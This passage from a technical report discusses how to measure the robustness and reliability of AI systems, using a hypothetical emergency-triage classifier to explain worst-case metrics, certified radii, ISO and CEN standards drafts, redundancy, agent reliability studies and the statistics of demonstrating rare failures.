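Two systems can have the same average accuracy under random changes but very different worst-case accuracy. A 200-character message has 199 pairs of neighbouring characters that could be swapped. Suppose each swap has an independent 1% chance of making the system fail. If the company tests one random swap per message, the system will be right 99% of the time, but the chance that it is right for all 199 swaps is 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 14%. If instead every swap caused a failure in 1% of messages and no swap did in the rest, average and worst-case accuracy would both be 99%.

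A company can test all 199 single swaps, but three swaps per message give about 1.3 million combinations, or about 6.5 billion runs for a test set of 5,000 messages. Testers therefore use an attack method to search for variants that make the system fail. For images, they often calculate which tiny change to the pixels would increase the model's error most. RobustBench, a public benchmark, standardises such tests. Because a search can miss failures, its result is an upper limit on true worst-case performance. A stronger attack can later lower the figure even if the system has not changed.

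Worst-case performance is a better measure of robustness to attacks than to accidental errors, because an attacker looks for the one swap that works, while a patient makes typing errors more or less at random. The measure gives a variant that occurs once in a million messages the same weight as one that occurs every day. A high W over a realistic set of variants is strong evidence of robustness, but a low W may mean that patients are in danger, or only that a determined attacker could find a weak spot.

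### The certified radius

Mathematical proof can replace the search in some cases. Let f(x) be the system's output for message x, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between a message and its variant, for instance the number of altered words. The largest safe distance around x is

r*(x) = the largest r such that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r

A certified radius is a distance proven to be no larger than r*, so the output cannot change within it. Tamponi and colleagues cite work that applies this idea to text, where the "maximal safe radius" describes how far word substitutions can change a text before the prediction changes. Such proofs rely on restrictive assumptions.

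A proof covers only the perturbations in its definition of distance. A proof for up to two substituted words, for example, does not cover a message that the form cuts off halfway. A proof also covers only the messages that the company examined. The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), calls this local robustness in a non-binding guide on robustness. Its example is a classifier that must still recognise a particular picture of a car after a rotation of 5 degrees, a guarantee that does not extend to other pictures. Global robustness would cover every possible input within a defined range and is much harder to specify when a single input feature, such as one pixel, has no meaning of its own.

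Most importantly, a certified output can be wrong. A system that marks every message as non-urgent never changes its answer, so its safe radius is unlimited even though it finds no emergencies. The company should therefore count only messages that have a certificate and that the system ranks correctly. Their share of the total is a lower limit on worst-case performance. If 700 of 1,000 urgent messages meet both conditions and an attack makes the system fail on 150, true worst-case performance lies between 70% and 85%, because the remaining 150 messages are unresolved.

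ISO's draft also describes statistical estimates of the smallest change that would alter a model's decision. These estimates are not proofs, and under the draft, testers should use them only to compare models, not to judge a model's robustness in absolute terms.

### How to get a flattering result

A provider can make a weak system look robust just by choosing a favourable metric. Version A misses 4% of urgent cases in clean messages and 8% in misspelt ones, so misspelling doubles the share of emergencies it misses. Suppose Version A also raises a false alarm for 5% of non-urgent messages, misspelt or not. Since only 2% of all messages are urgent, its overall accuracy would be 95.02% on clean messages and 94.94% on misspelt ones. The provider could then truthfully advertise that misspelling lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

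The provider has even more latitude in choosing the perturbation. In one AESIA example, the provider of a system that detects false complaints tests it by randomly changing 5% of the words in each text. In a 40-word message to the triage service, that would be two words. Suppose only the words "chest" and "pain" show that the message is urgent. A system that failed whenever either word was misspelt would still pass about 90% of the tests, because the random changes would usually miss both. A tester who deliberately misspelt the medical terms would find the weakness at once.

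Averaging over perturbations can also hide a failure. If a system loses nothing under nine perturbations and 20 points under the tenth, its average loss is 2 points. ISO's draft therefore requires a separate assessment of each perturbation where possible, and tests of meaningful combinations. Each part of the intended domain must meet its own threshold.

The draft is weaker on how providers choose the threshold. They must set it before the assessment and justify it in writing. But a provider that sets none at the outset may set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". If that evaluation already includes misspelt messages, the company will know version A loses 4 points and can set the limit at 5.

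AESIA's procedure has a similar gap. If a system isn't robust enough, the provider returns to an earlier step and can, for example, choose different metrics or run new experiments. This helps honest developers fix what they overlooked, but it also lets less honest ones change the test until the system passes, unless somebody checks the records of the failed attempts.

### The international standards

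The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report (ISO, 2021), gives an overview of existing methods and sorts them into three types. Statistical methods include measuring the drop in performance, formal methods use mathematical proof, and empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) explains how to use formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, is the draft with the threshold rules. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to an ISO project listing, but the standard is not yet finished.

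The draft defines a robust AI system as one that performs as well as usual "under any circumstances". No real system could literally meet that definition, and ISO treats it as a general goal that covers several narrower properties. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the system's intended use, such as background noise for a program that transcribes the German spoken in Germany. Out-of-domain robustness concerns conditions outside that use, such as Austrian German. Robustness can also concern a change in the mix of familiar inputs. If a program was built for equal numbers of men and women but 80% of its users are men, its overall performance may change even though no single recording is unusual.

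The draft also contains a useful test in which testers swap neighbouring letters in a text and check whether the output changes. The triage company could run this on a million old messages without asking a doctor to grade the answers. Like a certificate, the test shows whether an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong.

ISO/IEC 25059 is broader and describes the qualities for judging an AI system. It places robustness under reliability, alongside the qualities already used for ordinary software (arc42, *ISO/IEC 25059*). The European edition, ISO (2024), adopts the 2023 text unchanged. ISO is preparing a second edition and has closed the vote on the draft.

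Neither Part 3 nor AESIA's guide contains a numerical pass mark. ISO leaves the threshold to the organisation that carries out the assessment, and in AESIA's example of a system for promoting employees, the design team sets it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025), which translates the Act into practical checks, lists stress tests, red teaming, drift detection and other checks for technical robustness, but it also gives no level that a system should reach.

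### The European drafts

Following an ISO standard does not give a provider the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the content of each harmonised standard before listing it. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for the AI Act, and its work on robustness is late.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) mentions a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts. At that time, a single draft, prEN 18229-2, covered both accuracy and robustness, and AESIA expected it to become the foundational standard for assessing them.

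The committee has since reorganised the series. In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed the series' three parts as logging, transparency and human oversight, and did not include accuracy or robustness among the major drafts. Robustness is now Part 5, prEN 18229-5, and accuracy is Part 4. Both projects began on 4 August 2026, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, the German standards body. DIN still lists Part 2, the old number for both, under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but with an abstract about transparency.

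As of late 2026, there is no harmonised standard for robustness. The new project began sixteen months before the duties for Annex III systems start. In that time, the committee has to finish the text, national bodies have to comment and vote on it, and the Commission has to review it. The quality-management standard had been published by July 2026 but did not appear in the Official Journal until October. If the robustness standard takes as long as its predecessors, the triage company will have to design its tests without it.

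The standard may not set a pass mark even once it is published. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the standard's companion on accuracy as "not specific to any particular sector". If the robustness part has the same scope, it will apply to both exam scoring and emergency triage, so a common limit on errors is unlikely.

### General or sector-specific standards

Supporters of general standards want a small set of requirements that apply to every kind of AI system. Tamponi and colleagues report that the Commission's Joint Research Centre took this view in 2024, with sector-specific rules added only where strictly necessary. General standards are easier to write and keep up to date, and they give companies, buyers and authorities a common vocabulary. A firm that sells both a triage system and a tool for sorting job applications could use the same test records and procedures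 for both. General standards would also be ready sooner, because a committee that has struggled to finish one robustness standard would have more difficulty finishing eight.

The argument for sector-specific standards is that robustness depends on context. The Joint Research Centre wants general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses as well, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. They point out that the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC asks for specifications for particular uses where relevant. At a minimum, the standards must offer providers a range of technical options and guidance on applying them. Without such detail, providers have to interpret general rules themselves, and some will choose the interpretation that is easiest for them.

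These positions are largely compatible. A general standard can require every provider to set its metric, perturbations and threshold before testing, to report performance with and without the perturbations, and to keep a record of failed tests. But it cannot determine how many emergencies a triage system may miss because patients' messages contain spelling mistakes. Setting that limit requires doctors, data on how patients write, and a judgement about how much delay is acceptable. According to DIN, the scope of the earlier combined draft included general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular fields. Such a method still leaves the final threshold to the provider, whereas a sector standard could set it.

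Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered system, with general standards at the top and sector-specific ones below. They would add a catalogue of perturbations for each field and a public collection of good testing methods, to which providers could contribute. The collection would help because benchmarks can become outdated within months, while standards take years. However, providers have an interest in contributing tests that their own products pass. The standards bodies would maintain the collection, but new entries would be purely informative until an official update, so a provider could ignore a stricter test that a competitor proposed.

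## How reliability engineering defines dependable behaviour

A robustness test measures how much worse a system performs when conditions change. An emergency service that buys the triage system will also want to know how often the system will fail in a normal year. Reliability engineering, which grew out of work on machinery and electronics, has terms and calculations for this. They apply only partly to software, and even less well to learned models.

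### Faults, errors and failures

In everyday speech a "bug" can be a flaw in a program, a wrong value in memory or a crash. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives each its own name. The crash is a failure, an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. The wrong value is an error, a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. The flaw is a fault, the cause of an error.

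Suppose the triage model has learned that messages mentioning a holiday are rarely urgent. This is a fault, and it stays dormant until someone with chest pain writes from a hotel. The model then gives the message an urgency score of 2 out of 10 instead of 9, which is an error. If the keyword check detects "chest pain" and raises the score, the patient never notices. Otherwise the message appears near the bottom of the nurses' screen, and the system has failed.

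Correct service means that the system does its job, which is not always the same as following its specification. If the specification left out small children, the system could meet it in full and still fail a child. Avižienis and colleagues point out that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was one. The problem is worse for learned models, because their specification is often little more than a set of graded examples. The triage company therefore needs to define failure before it counts failures. For instance, it could say the system fails whenever it places a message that doctors grade as urgent below tenth in the queue.

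Dependability is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. It includes reliability and other properties, such as availability, which is readiness for use. A system that crashes every hour and restarts within a second is available nearly all the time but is not reliable.

### The failure rate

Reliability in the strict engineering sense is a probability, and engineers often calculate it from the failure rate λ, the expected number of failures per hour or per use. If λ is constant, the probability of no failure up to time t is

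R(t) = exp(−λt)

The formula follows from dividing the time t into n short intervals. The chance of a failure in each is about λt/n, so the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λt) as n grows. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that this exponential distribution is the only one with a constant failure rate and that its mean time to failure is 1/λ. It fits the flat middle of the "bathtub curve", the years after defective parts have broken and before the rest wear out. *ETL 1110-2-560*, US Army Corps of Engineers guidance on mature equipment, applies it to the same period.

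The formula also works with the number of uses in place of hours. If the triage system fails on 1 message in 10,000, the average gap between failures is 10,000 messages, or about 18 days. The probability of one day without a failure is exp(−0.055), about 95%. The probability of 18 days without one is only 37%, so the average gap is not a guaranteed minimum.

Software does not wear out with age, but its failure rate depends on what people use it for, so a constant failure rate is a strong assumption. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, called the operational profile a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used" and wanted developers to use it to divide their effort among functions.

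Suppose the triage system fails on 1 in 20,000 messages about adults and 1 in 1,000 messages about children. If 5% of its 200,000 messages a year concern children, it fails about 20 times a year. If a children's clinic then joins the service and that share rises to 30%, with the total unchanged, the system fails about 67 times a year, although nobody has changed it. A reliability figure therefore means little without the operational profile it is based on.

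### How reliability differs from robustness

A system can be reliable without being robust. Suppose a triage system fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages. On one day in five years, a network fault cuts off every message after the first line, and the system fails on 1 in 10. Over the five years, it fails about 100 times in ordinary use and 55 times on that single day. Its overall failure rate is still only about 1 in 6,500, so the bad day can't be detected from the average.

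A second system fails on 1 in 100 ordinary messages and on 1.1 in 100 of the shortened ones. The network fault hardly affects it, so it is very robust, but it fails 2,000 times a year. The emergency service would want to see both figures before buying either system.

Some researchers relate the terms differently. Avižienis and colleagues treat robustness as dependability with respect to faults that come from outside the system, and some researchers studying AI agents have recently counted it as one part of reliability.

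### Worn parts and design faults

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. When a pump's bearing fails at random, an identical pump beside it may run for another five years. A software fault, by contrast, is present in every copy from the first day, so if two servers run the same triage model and both receive the message from the hotel, both will rank it too low.

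Avižienis and colleagues consider identical channels (components that each do the whole job) suitable for handling physical faults, because hardware parts tend to fail independently. The channels need separate designs to protect against a persistent design fault. Identical channels can also help with "elusive" faults, which depend on rare combinations of circumstances, so a second attempt may succeed.

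A language model that picks at random among likely outputs makes both random and consistent mistakes. The company could run it three times on each message and take the majority answer. The vote is right about 90% of the time on a message that the model gets right in 80% of runs, but only about 10% of the time on a message that it gets right in 20% of runs. Voting therefore removes some of the random variation, but makes errors more frequent on messages that the model usually gets wrong.

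Retraining a model can change its answers to messages unrelated to the reason for the update, whereas an engineer who replaces a bearing knows that the rest of the pump is unchanged. ISO/IEC warns that continuous improvement undermines verification and validation because the system's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. If the triage company updates its model every month, each version handles about 16,700 messages. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that means one or two failures per version, too few to tell whether the latest update made the model more or less reliable.

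One advantage of software over pumps is that copies of a program are exactly alike, whereas pumps from the same factory always differ slightly. If ten emergency services use the same version for similar patients, the company can therefore pool their records.

### Redundancy and shared causes

Suppose a system has two channels and fails only when both do. If each channel fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or once in a million uses. Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel. These shared causes disable both channels with probability 0.1 × 0.001, or once in 10,000 uses. Independent failures add only 0.0009 × 0.0009, less than one in a million. A system handling 200,000 messages a year would average one double failure every five years if all failures were independent,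 but 20 a year with the shared causes.

Adding a third channel with the same weakness would leave the figure at about once in 10,000. The company would gain more by reducing the proportion of shared failures from 10% to 5%, which would halve the double failures.

N-version programming is the classic attempt to obtain independent channels in software. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the first proposal to 1978. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

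Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. The correct answers came from a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

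Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, when about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but can give wrong results at a computer's limited precision. Programs from the two universities failed on the same tests, so a common teacher cannot explain the result.

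Knight and Leveson's counts also show that adding a second program greatly reduces failures. An average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, while an average pair failed together on about 13. A pair therefore failed about 50 times less often than a single program, but about 36 times more often than it would have if the programs failed independently. The programs were short, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other applications. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than theory predicts.

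The remaining uncertainty matters most for systems that must be extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

### Backup systems and models that check models

Buscemi and colleagues turn Article 15's suggestion of redundancy into a check that redundant components exist. A second copy of the triage model on another server would satisfy that check. The copy would protect patients if the first server broke down, but not if the model misclassified their messages. An assessor should ask how often the backup fails on the messages that the main system gets wrong.

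The best backup for the triage system may be one that does not read the messages, such as a timer that moves any message to the top of the queue after 20 minutes. Unlike the keyword check, the timer is not affected by misspellings. It is weaker in a flu wave, when the nurses may have more overdue messages than they can answer.

Two channels can also be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, whose flap and slat control runs two programs and disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. In a Swedish railway system, signals turn red when two programs disagree. The triage company could send a message straight to a nurse whenever two models rank it very differently. This check would still miss messages that both models rank too low.

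The same reasoning applies when one AI model checks another. Knight and Leveson studied human programmers, so their figures do not carry over, but developers train many language models on overlapping text with similar methods, and these models probably share blind spots. A company can measure the overlap by counting the errors that both models make. Suppose each of two models misses 40 of 1,000 urgent messages. If the misses were independent, both models would miss the same message only about 1.6 times, and the second would catch about 38 of the first one's 40 misses. If the company finds that both models missed 12 messages, the second model catches only 28 of the 40, which is still useful but well short of 38.

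The problem also affects testing. In the 1980s, some engineers proposed running two programs on large numbers of inputs and treating their agreement as proof of a correct answer, which would have saved the work of preparing answers by hand. Knight and Leveson objected that this assumes the programs fail independently, which was in doubt. A company that uses a second model to grade the first one's test answers makes the same assumption, and any mistake the models share will be counted as a success. Shape of Code reports that language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people are again experimenting with writing many programs from one specification. Twenty programs written by one model probably vary less than twenty written by different programmers.

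### The reliability of AI agents

An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs will succeed eight times in a row about 43% of the time if the runs are independent, since 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would have to succeed in about 98.7% of its runs.

Runs of the same task are often not independent. One agent might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth, while another fails at random in a tenth of its runs on every task. Both have a success rate of 90%. If someone picks a task at random and repeats it eight times, the first agent has a 90% chance of succeeding every time, while the second has a 43% chance. The first is also easier to manage, because its developers can find the task it fails on and assign that task to a person.

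A single benchmark run cannot distinguish these agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore propose twelve metrics in four groups. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times, with further runs in which tools failed, data formats changed or instructions were reworded.

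| Group | What the metrics measure | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions, order of actions and cost | Outcomes varied a lot; agents chose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, format changes or rewording, divided by normal accuracy | Near the maximum for faults and formats; very uneven for rewording |
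| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | Better match in recent models; no clear improvement in separation on GAIA |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds most common |

For outcome consistency, the researchers take the share p of successful runs on each task, calculate (2p − 1)² and average the results over all tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the metric is meant to measure consistency separately from ability. However, the score still depends partly on ability. With many runs, an agent that succeeds at random in 90% of runs on every task would score 0.64, and one that succeeds in 99% would score 0.96. An agent with a 50% chance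 of success on each run would average 0.2 with five runs per task, instead of the 0 it would approach with many runs.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

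These results are good evidence that higher accuracy does not automatically make an agent consistent, but weaker evidence for the "industry-wide plateau" that Rabanser and colleagues see. Two of the three robustness scores were already near their maximum, so the overall score had less room to rise. The study used only two benchmarks, each with one set of supporting software, and does not cover models released since mid-2026. An older model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agents had broken rules, so the safety results depend on its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation.

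They also accept that their metrics do not measure reliability in the classical sense. For a general agent, nobody has defined the operational profile, the operating conditions or even what counts as a failure. The triage system is an easier case because it has one kind of input and a limited group of users, and the company can define failure in advance. The company can therefore estimate a classical failure rate for its ranking model, but would find this much harder if it replaced the model with an agent that also books appointments and writes to patients.

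Like the 2019 guidelines, Rabanser and colleagues would require more of a system that works without supervision. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. *AI at work* (2021) describes IEC 61508 as the basic standard for such functions in hardware and software. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) says the standard can cover, for example, decision-support tools whose wrong results may affect safety. The triage system also fits this description.

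IEC 61508 uses four Safety Integrity Levels, or SILs. For a function that acts only when needed, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in ten demands, and SIL 4 fewer than one in 10,000. Engineers can calculate such probabilities for hardware that fails at random. For software faults, the level instead determines which safety measures they must take during development.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) argues that choosing measures by SIL hardly works for machine learning, because many of the traditional measures assume that people wrote a specification and then code that follows it. The paper recommends assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An assurance case can fit the triage system much better than a fixed list of measures,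 but it gives the company more freedom to choose favourable evidence, so its value depends heavily on who reviews it.

ISO/IEC's 2024 report notes that mature safety standards do not yet cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The report classifies cases by how the system uses AI and by how well existing methods suit the technology. At usage level A1, AI can make automated decisions within a safety-related system. At level D, engineers have isolated the AI so that it cannot affect the safety function. Class I technology is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing standards.

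The report also covers non-AI safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system. These are often the most practical solution, because engineers can apply the established methods to them without having to prove that the model is always right. The 20-minute timer would be such a function, since it can limit how long a patient waits, although it cannot correct the ranking.

Binding requirements for AI inside safety functions are still being prepared. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508-1, planned for publication in September 2026. According to the draft text from BSI, the British standards body, it applies to class I algorithms, but to class II algorithms only with extra requirements from a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The SIL concept can apply to the hardware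 that runs algorithms of any class, so a high SIL for the computer need not apply to the model. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* entry describes the new specification as a supplement to existing safety standards that covers both AI within safety functions and conventional protection around AI. A companion part with examples was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

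As of 2022, IEC 61508 was not a harmonised standard under any EU product directive, although *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* notes that manufacturers could use compliance with it to support a declaration of conformity. Compliance can help the triage company argue that its timer and other protective functions are sound, but it gives no presumption that the product meets Article 15.

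## How many tests it takes to show that failures are rare

Suppose the triage company wants to claim that its system fails on no more than 1 message in 10,000, or about 20 of the 200,000 messages in a year. As before, a failure is an urgent message placed below tenth in the queue. To support the claim, the company can test the system on old messages that doctors have graded. Even if the system handles all of them correctly, the number of messages tested limits how low a failure rate the company can claim.

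### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the system fails on a message. If the tests are independent and the company draws them at random from real use, the probability of no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to reject every value of p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is

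p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,667 | 120 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |

The company therefore needs 30,000 tests without a failure, and even that result is compatible with 20 failures a year. If it tested only 5,000 messages and found no failures, the result would be compatible with 120 failures a year.

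A system that fails on exactly 1 message in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. If the company repeated the test ten times with new messages, the chance of at least one run without failures would be about 40%, so a buyer should ask how many runs there were. The test can also reject systems that meet the claim. A system that fails on only 1 message in 20,000, half the claimed rate, would pass just 22% of the time.

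The company can make the test result depend less on luck by planning to allow a failure. The probability of at most one failure in n tests is about e^(−np) × (1 + np), which falls to 5% when np is 4.74. Allowing one failure therefore raises the number of tests from 30,000 to about 47,000, and allowing two raises it to about 63,000. The company should choose the number of tests in advance. If it plans 30,000 tests and extends to 47,000 only after a failure, a system at the limit has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to almost 8%.

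### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to be far more reliable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit.

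*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes a similar calculation for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester with one unit would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten units.

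Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how long a system is likely to keep working after a period t₀ without failures. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system, the probability that it runs for a further period t is

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. The formula also works with messages in place of hours. After 30,000 clean tests, the triage system would have an even chance of handling the next 30,000 messages, less than two months' worth, without a failure. Its chance of going a year without one would be 13%.

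Engineers normally repair the faults they find, and reliability growth models use the record of past repairs to predict the failure rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

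Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

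Testing can still be useful for more modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They say the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

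The triage system is fairly easy to test because it receives a message only every two or three minutes and a computer can run test messages much faster. Butler and Finelli accept that such "slow" systems are easier to test. In their example, a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, which cuts the expected test time from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They add that somebody also has to judge whether each answer is correct. If a doctor needs two minutes per message, grading 30,000 messages takes 1,000 hours, which is expensive but possible.

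### The driving-miles calculation

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

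That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate near the human level to within 20%, a developer would need to observe 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much easier to study. Human driving results in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety from fatal crashes before release.

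Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), it now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so it probably passed 275 million in July.

Waymo's record is strong evidence about injuries. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo publishes the data, so outsiders can check the calculation. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

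The evidence about deaths is weaker. The 275-million-mile figure applies only if there are no deaths, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo does not list deaths separately and acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The human death rate of 1.09 covers all American roads and vehicles, including motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets in five urban areas. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a similar concern because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. If the human death rate on those streets were half the national rate, Waymo would need 550 million miles without a death.

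Waymo also drove these miles after putting the cars into service, with passengers on board and other people on the road. Its record therefore supports Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about what a company can show before release.

### When the rule of three gives too low a limit

The rule of three applies only to independent tests. Suppose the triage company has only 1,000 graded messages and asks a language model to reword each one in 30 ways. If all versions of a message succeed or fail together, the resulting 30,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 1,000. The true limit would then be 3 in 1,000, or 600 failures a year instead of the 20 calculated from 30,000 independent tests. In practice, results would probably differ somewhat between versions of a message, and the limit would lie between those figures.

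The company also has to know the operational profile, the mix of messages in real use. If 5% of its 30,000 test messages concern children, it has tested only 1,500 of those, and the limit on their failure rate is 1 in 500. This hardly matters while such messages are rare. If a children's clinic joins and messages about children rise to 60,000 a year, the test results would be compatible with 120 failures a year on those messages. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

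Testers must also recognise failures when they occur. If graders overlook one failure in five at random, the company needs 37,500 clean tests instead of 30,000. If they always overlook the same kind of failure, more tests won't reveal it. For example, some heart attacks begin with symptoms that read like indigestion, and if doctors grade those messages as harmless, they will pass a system that ranks them low.

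Finally, the system has to stay the same. If the company finds a failure on test 29,000 and repairs the fault, it cannot just run the remaining 1,000 tests, because the repair may have added a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that running the software for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a repair. They cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where another repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. If the triage company updated its model every month and tested each version fully, it would need 360,000 graded tests a year, far more than the number of messages its customer sends.

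Waymo faces the same difficulty and pools the miles from all its software releases. It points out that studies of older safety technology do this too, and that splitting the data by release would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far, but it provides less evidence about the latest release.

### Counting earlier evidence

A company usually knows something about its system before the test starts. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate that testers then update with the results. In a simple case of Littlewood and Strigini's model, the prior counts as b extra tests without a failure, and the limit becomes

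p ≈ 3/(b + n)

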